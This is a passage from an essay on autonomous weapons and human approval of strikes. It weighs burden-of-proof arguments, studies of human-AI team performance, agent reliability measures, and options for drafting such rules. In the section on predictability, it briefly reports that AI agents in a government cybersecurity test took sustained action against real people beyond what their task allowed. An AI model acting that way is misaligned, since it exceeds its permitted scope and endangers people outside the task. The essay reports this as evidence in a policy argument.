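The philosopher Maciek Zając (2024), in *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, argues that anyone who wants to field an autonomous weapon has to show that it can obey the laws of war, in rigorous tests that resemble its intended use. He suspects that many designs based on machine learning will fail, and that for a time all of them may. But he adds that anyone who wants to ban the weapons for some other reason has to prove the case for the ban.

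He bases this on a government's duty to defend its citizens. Ukraine, Taiwan and South Korea can protect their people's rights only as long as their armed forces and allies deter or resist an attack. Giving up a weapon that might transform its defence would put such a country at serious risk, so the reason for asking it to do so must be as weighty and as widely accepted as national defence itself. People must also be willing to apply that reason to other kinds of weapons. The laws of war need no such justification because they already allow for military necessity.

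Zając thinks supporters of a ban have not met this burden. A single counterexample would refute the claim that no autonomous weapon could ever obey the laws of war, and he offers fighter drones that attack in airspace closed to civilian traffic. Every aircraft there is military, and in long-range combat a crew can leave the fight only by bailing out. He takes the danger to nuclear stability seriously but thinks it calls for limits on certain weapons rather than a general ban. He also rejects the argument from dignity because, he argues, an attacker who obeys the laws of war already respects enemy soldiers as far as combat allows, and sparing them beyond that would endanger other people.

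On this view, the objectors have a burden from the start, but it matters little while machines keep failing tests. Once a machine passes, only the objectors' burden remains, and they may have spent ten years collecting evidence about errors instead of preparing to meet it.

The scheme favours the weapons more than Zając admits. It assumes a large military advantage, which he concedes is somewhat speculative. That advantage would shrink if the enemy had the same weapons. If only universally accepted values count, national defence will nearly always take priority, because every government accepts it and few accept a principle that would restrain them.

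Wood (2026) argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that critics misunderstand the rule of distinction when they infer a breach from a weapon's unreliability. If he is right, a law based on error rates needs a separate justification.

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, says manufacturers and armed forces should have to prove that a weapon identifies moving or unexpected targets significantly better than people do in similar circumstances. If they succeeded, she thinks there would be an obligation to use the weapon, much as Anderson and Waxman's argument implies. Under her proposal, a single set of test results could therefore change the rules from requiring a human decision to forbidding one.

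### When the person becomes the weak link

Parliament might keep the human as an additional check, on the theory that two judges are better than one. Experiments only partly support this theory.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

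On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both where people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. When identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the machine. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they studied, a human made the final decision, as the law in the example requires.

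If targeting works the same way, the approver starts to do harm at about the point where the law loses its justification. But the experiments involved doctors, students and online workers, not soldiers choosing targets, and their results varied widely. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the overall loss disappears if one counts only the studies from 2022 and 2023.

Later research has mostly found the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The researchers themselves checked only small samples of the agents' work. In an interview that MIT published, a researcher described an AI that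 was more accurate than about three-quarters of radiologists. Seeing the AI's assessments moved the radiologists' own assessments closer to the AI's, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average.

A human approver is most useful when the machine has low confidence, but people may do badly in those cases too. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. The AI was wrong on 76 of them, and people who saw its wrong answers adopted them more than half the time.

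None of this is inevitable. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) proves that, in a mathematical model, a perfectly rational person who combines the machine's evidence with their own is never less accurate than either alone. But in the same model, a more capable AI can make a team of less rational people worse. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AIs answered 81.7 per cent of questions correctly. The people alone answered slightly more than a third correctly, and the best AI on each team answered about three-quarters correctly.

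*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned whether their answers were right. When people received both this feedback and the AI's explanations, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (g = 0.3), though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. When people received explanations but no feedback, the two together did worse than the better one alone (g = −0.31). An army could give people who approve strikes feedback in training, but in combat they may never learn whom a strike killed.

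These experiments also count every error equally, which is misleading when the approver can only stop attacks. Suppose the machine proposes 100 strikes, 4 of them wrong. The approver stops one of the 4, but also stops 6 of the 96 lawful strikes. Total mistakes rise from 4 to 9, but wrongful strikes fall from 4 to 3. Someone who cares mainly about civilians could therefore want to keep an approver who is less accurate than the machine.

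This capability-based reason still holds after machines become more reliable than people, but it cannot support the law in the example, which is based on a comparison between machines and people, not between machines with and without a human veto. The reason also has limits, because the enemies who escape through the 6 mistaken vetoes may kill people, and commanders may let the machine propose more doubtful targets if they know that somebody will check them.

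### No second reason in reserve

Rosert and Sauer had warned campaigners not to rely on an argument that could fail if machines improved. People understandably postpone preparing another, since allies who agree about errors may disagree about dignity or consent. A rule about errors also builds expertise in weapons testing and statistics, which is little help in deciding who should be held responsible for a lawful killing.

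If defenders of human control turn to accountability only after the machine has passed its tests, their opponents will call it an excuse. That would be unfair, since making an argument late doesn't weaken it, but a diplomat or minister who spent years saying "the machine makes too many mistakes" will have trouble persuading anyone that mistakes were never the main point. They would also be short of time, because treaty talks take years and a rule based on error rates could lose its justification on the day the test results come out.

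Medicine may face the same problem sooner. According to a summary by Epocrates, a reference service for doctors, Emanuel and colleagues argued in JAMA in August 2026 that AI alone will probably soon provide better care on five basic cognitive tasks than doctors can, either by themselves or with AI under their control. But health insurance has no category for care without a clinician, and liability rules are written for care that a human supervises. If the only reason for these arrangements is that doctors provide better care than AI, they will be hard to defend once that is no longer true.

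### More accurate, but not much more predictable

The example measured a machine by a single number. Real machines can improve on that number while barely improving in other ways that matter, so a rule with several technical conditions may lose its support slowly.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents on tasks with several steps, such as researching a question online or changing an airline booking. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and introduced faults. They scored the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and averaged the scores across tasks.

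Suppose one agent succeeds in 80 per cent of its attempts at every task. Its consistency score is (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. Another always succeeds at 80 per cent of the tasks and always fails at the rest, so it scores 1. They are equally accurate, but people could learn to keep the second away from the tasks it fails. A commander could likewise keep a weapon out of towns if it failed only there, but that would not help with a weapon that failed unpredictably everywhere.

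Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that accuracy rose steeply over the two years, while overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only a little. The most accurate agent got 80 per cent of its tasks right and scored 0.77 for overall consistency, while an agent that got only 28 per cent right scored 0.76. On the more open-ended of the two sets of tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

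The agents did break fewer rules, and their average confidence came closer to their actual success rate. But on the open-ended tasks, recent models were not noticeably better at identifying which answers were wrong. A weapon would need that ability in order to hold fire at the right moments, because Arkin's certainty threshold protects a farmer only if the software is less certain when the target is a farmer.

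Errors also differ in how much harm they do. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) observes that most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic. If one of the machine's 4 errors is a strike on a hospital, the machine may be more dangerous than it was when it made 8 errors that each did less harm.

Booking flights is not much like recognising trucks from a drone, and developers have since released stronger models. But recent evidence on leading models also counts against assuming that greater capability brings predictable conduct. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. It calls this one of several such incidents across the sector. In *Evidence & Trends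 in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wrote in December that developers still cannot guarantee that such systems will always behave as intended.

A law that required few errors, consistency and a low risk of catastrophe might therefore last for years after the crossing. It would still lose its last technical justification once the machine met all three conditions.

### Limits that gave way without better machines

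Rules that are not based on accuracy can fail too. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, and in April Finland announced that it also planned to leave. All five gave the required six months' notice that summer, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine also announced that it would leave, although under the treaty a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war.

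The governments left the mine ban treaty because they feared a Russian attack and wanted mines to defend their borders, not because mines had become better at telling soldiers from children. The case is imperfect evidence about legitimacy-based arguments, because campaigners had won the ban largely by arguing that mines kill civilians indiscriminately. Still, it shows that an unconditional ban can give way when a state feels threatened enough. Most parties stayed in the treaty, including Norway, which also borders Russia.

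Google's 2018 pledge was closer to a limit of principle, because it made no exception for accurate weapons. After thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google published a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. The company removed the list in February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote about global competition in AI and argued that democracies should lead in the field. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but does not rule out weapons.

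Google's limit ended as abruptly as the law in the example, and with less warning than the mine treaty required, because the company could rewrite its promise at any time. Any rule can lose its political support. But an employee who thought in 2018 that Google should not build weapons had the same reason to think so in 2025, and could say that the company was wrong to change its policy. Someone who supported the law in the example only because of errors cannot make that complaint when it ends, because their own reasoning implies that it should end.

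### Four ways to write the rule

The people who write a rule can decide in advance what better machines should do to it.

| Rule | Effect when the machine's errors fall from 8 to 4 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval until a named body certifies that the machine is better | Approval ends wherever the certificate applies | The body may be wrong or under pressure |
| Human approval until a fixed review date | None before the review | The rule may outlast its reason, or lapse for lack of agreement |
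| Ban on targeting people | None | States can leave, or refuse to join |
| Human decision required on two separate grounds | The ground about errors lapses and the other remains | The second ground is harder to agree on |

A reliability threshold suits people who care only about errors. If the rule names a certifier, an army that wants the weapon can't approve it on its own. Rabanser and colleagues recommend minimum scores for consistency and safety before anyone deploys an agent, as in aviation, where American regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They also warn that developers may learn to score well without fixing the underlying faults. Zając expects armed forces and manufacturers to press for lower standards. Cummings would add a penalty for failures by ending American weapon makers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

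The certificate also has to be narrow. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that reliability depends on the task and the user. The certificate should therefore name the weapon, the task, the surroundings and the training of the crew. Human approval would then end in one setting at a time, perhaps at sea long before it ended in towns, so the rule would collapse much less suddenly.

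A fixed review date gives everyone time to prepare other arguments, but waiting for it can lead to more errors. If the machine becomes more reliable than people one year into a five-year term and the army attacks 1,000 targets a year, the law in the example causes about 40 additional errors before the review. If states decide by consensus, a single objector can preserve a rule that continues by default or end one that lapses unless renewed.

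A ban on letting machines target people remains in force when the machines improve, but each improvement puts pressure on it by raising the number of errors an army might have avoided without the ban. If its supporters have defended it only as a precaution against errors, they will have no answer to that objection.

A rule could require a human decision on two independent grounds. The first is that machines misidentify targets more often than people do. The second is that someone who knows why a person is to be killed must be able to answer for the killing. The text would have to state that either ground is enough. Otherwise, once machines no longer made more of these errors than people, a government could argue that the second ground only supported the first and that neither still applied.

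Under the capability-based argument, the human's job is to catch the machine's errors, and a certifier could decide when that is no longer useful. The legitimacy-based argument requires a human to make a considered decision however accurate the machine is, so a rule based on it has to exclude the kind of rubber-stamping that B. described in Gaza.

This design, like the dignity objection, requires accepting more additional errors as machines improve. In the example, requiring a person to decide afresh adds one error per 100 attacks when the machine makes four, and four when it makes one. A human who could only veto the machine's proposals might add no wrongful strikes, so the drafters would have good reason to choose that arrangement if it satisfied the second ground. If it did not, they should say at the outset that they accept the additional errors, because supporters who learn of them only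 after the first ground has lapsed may well abandon the second.
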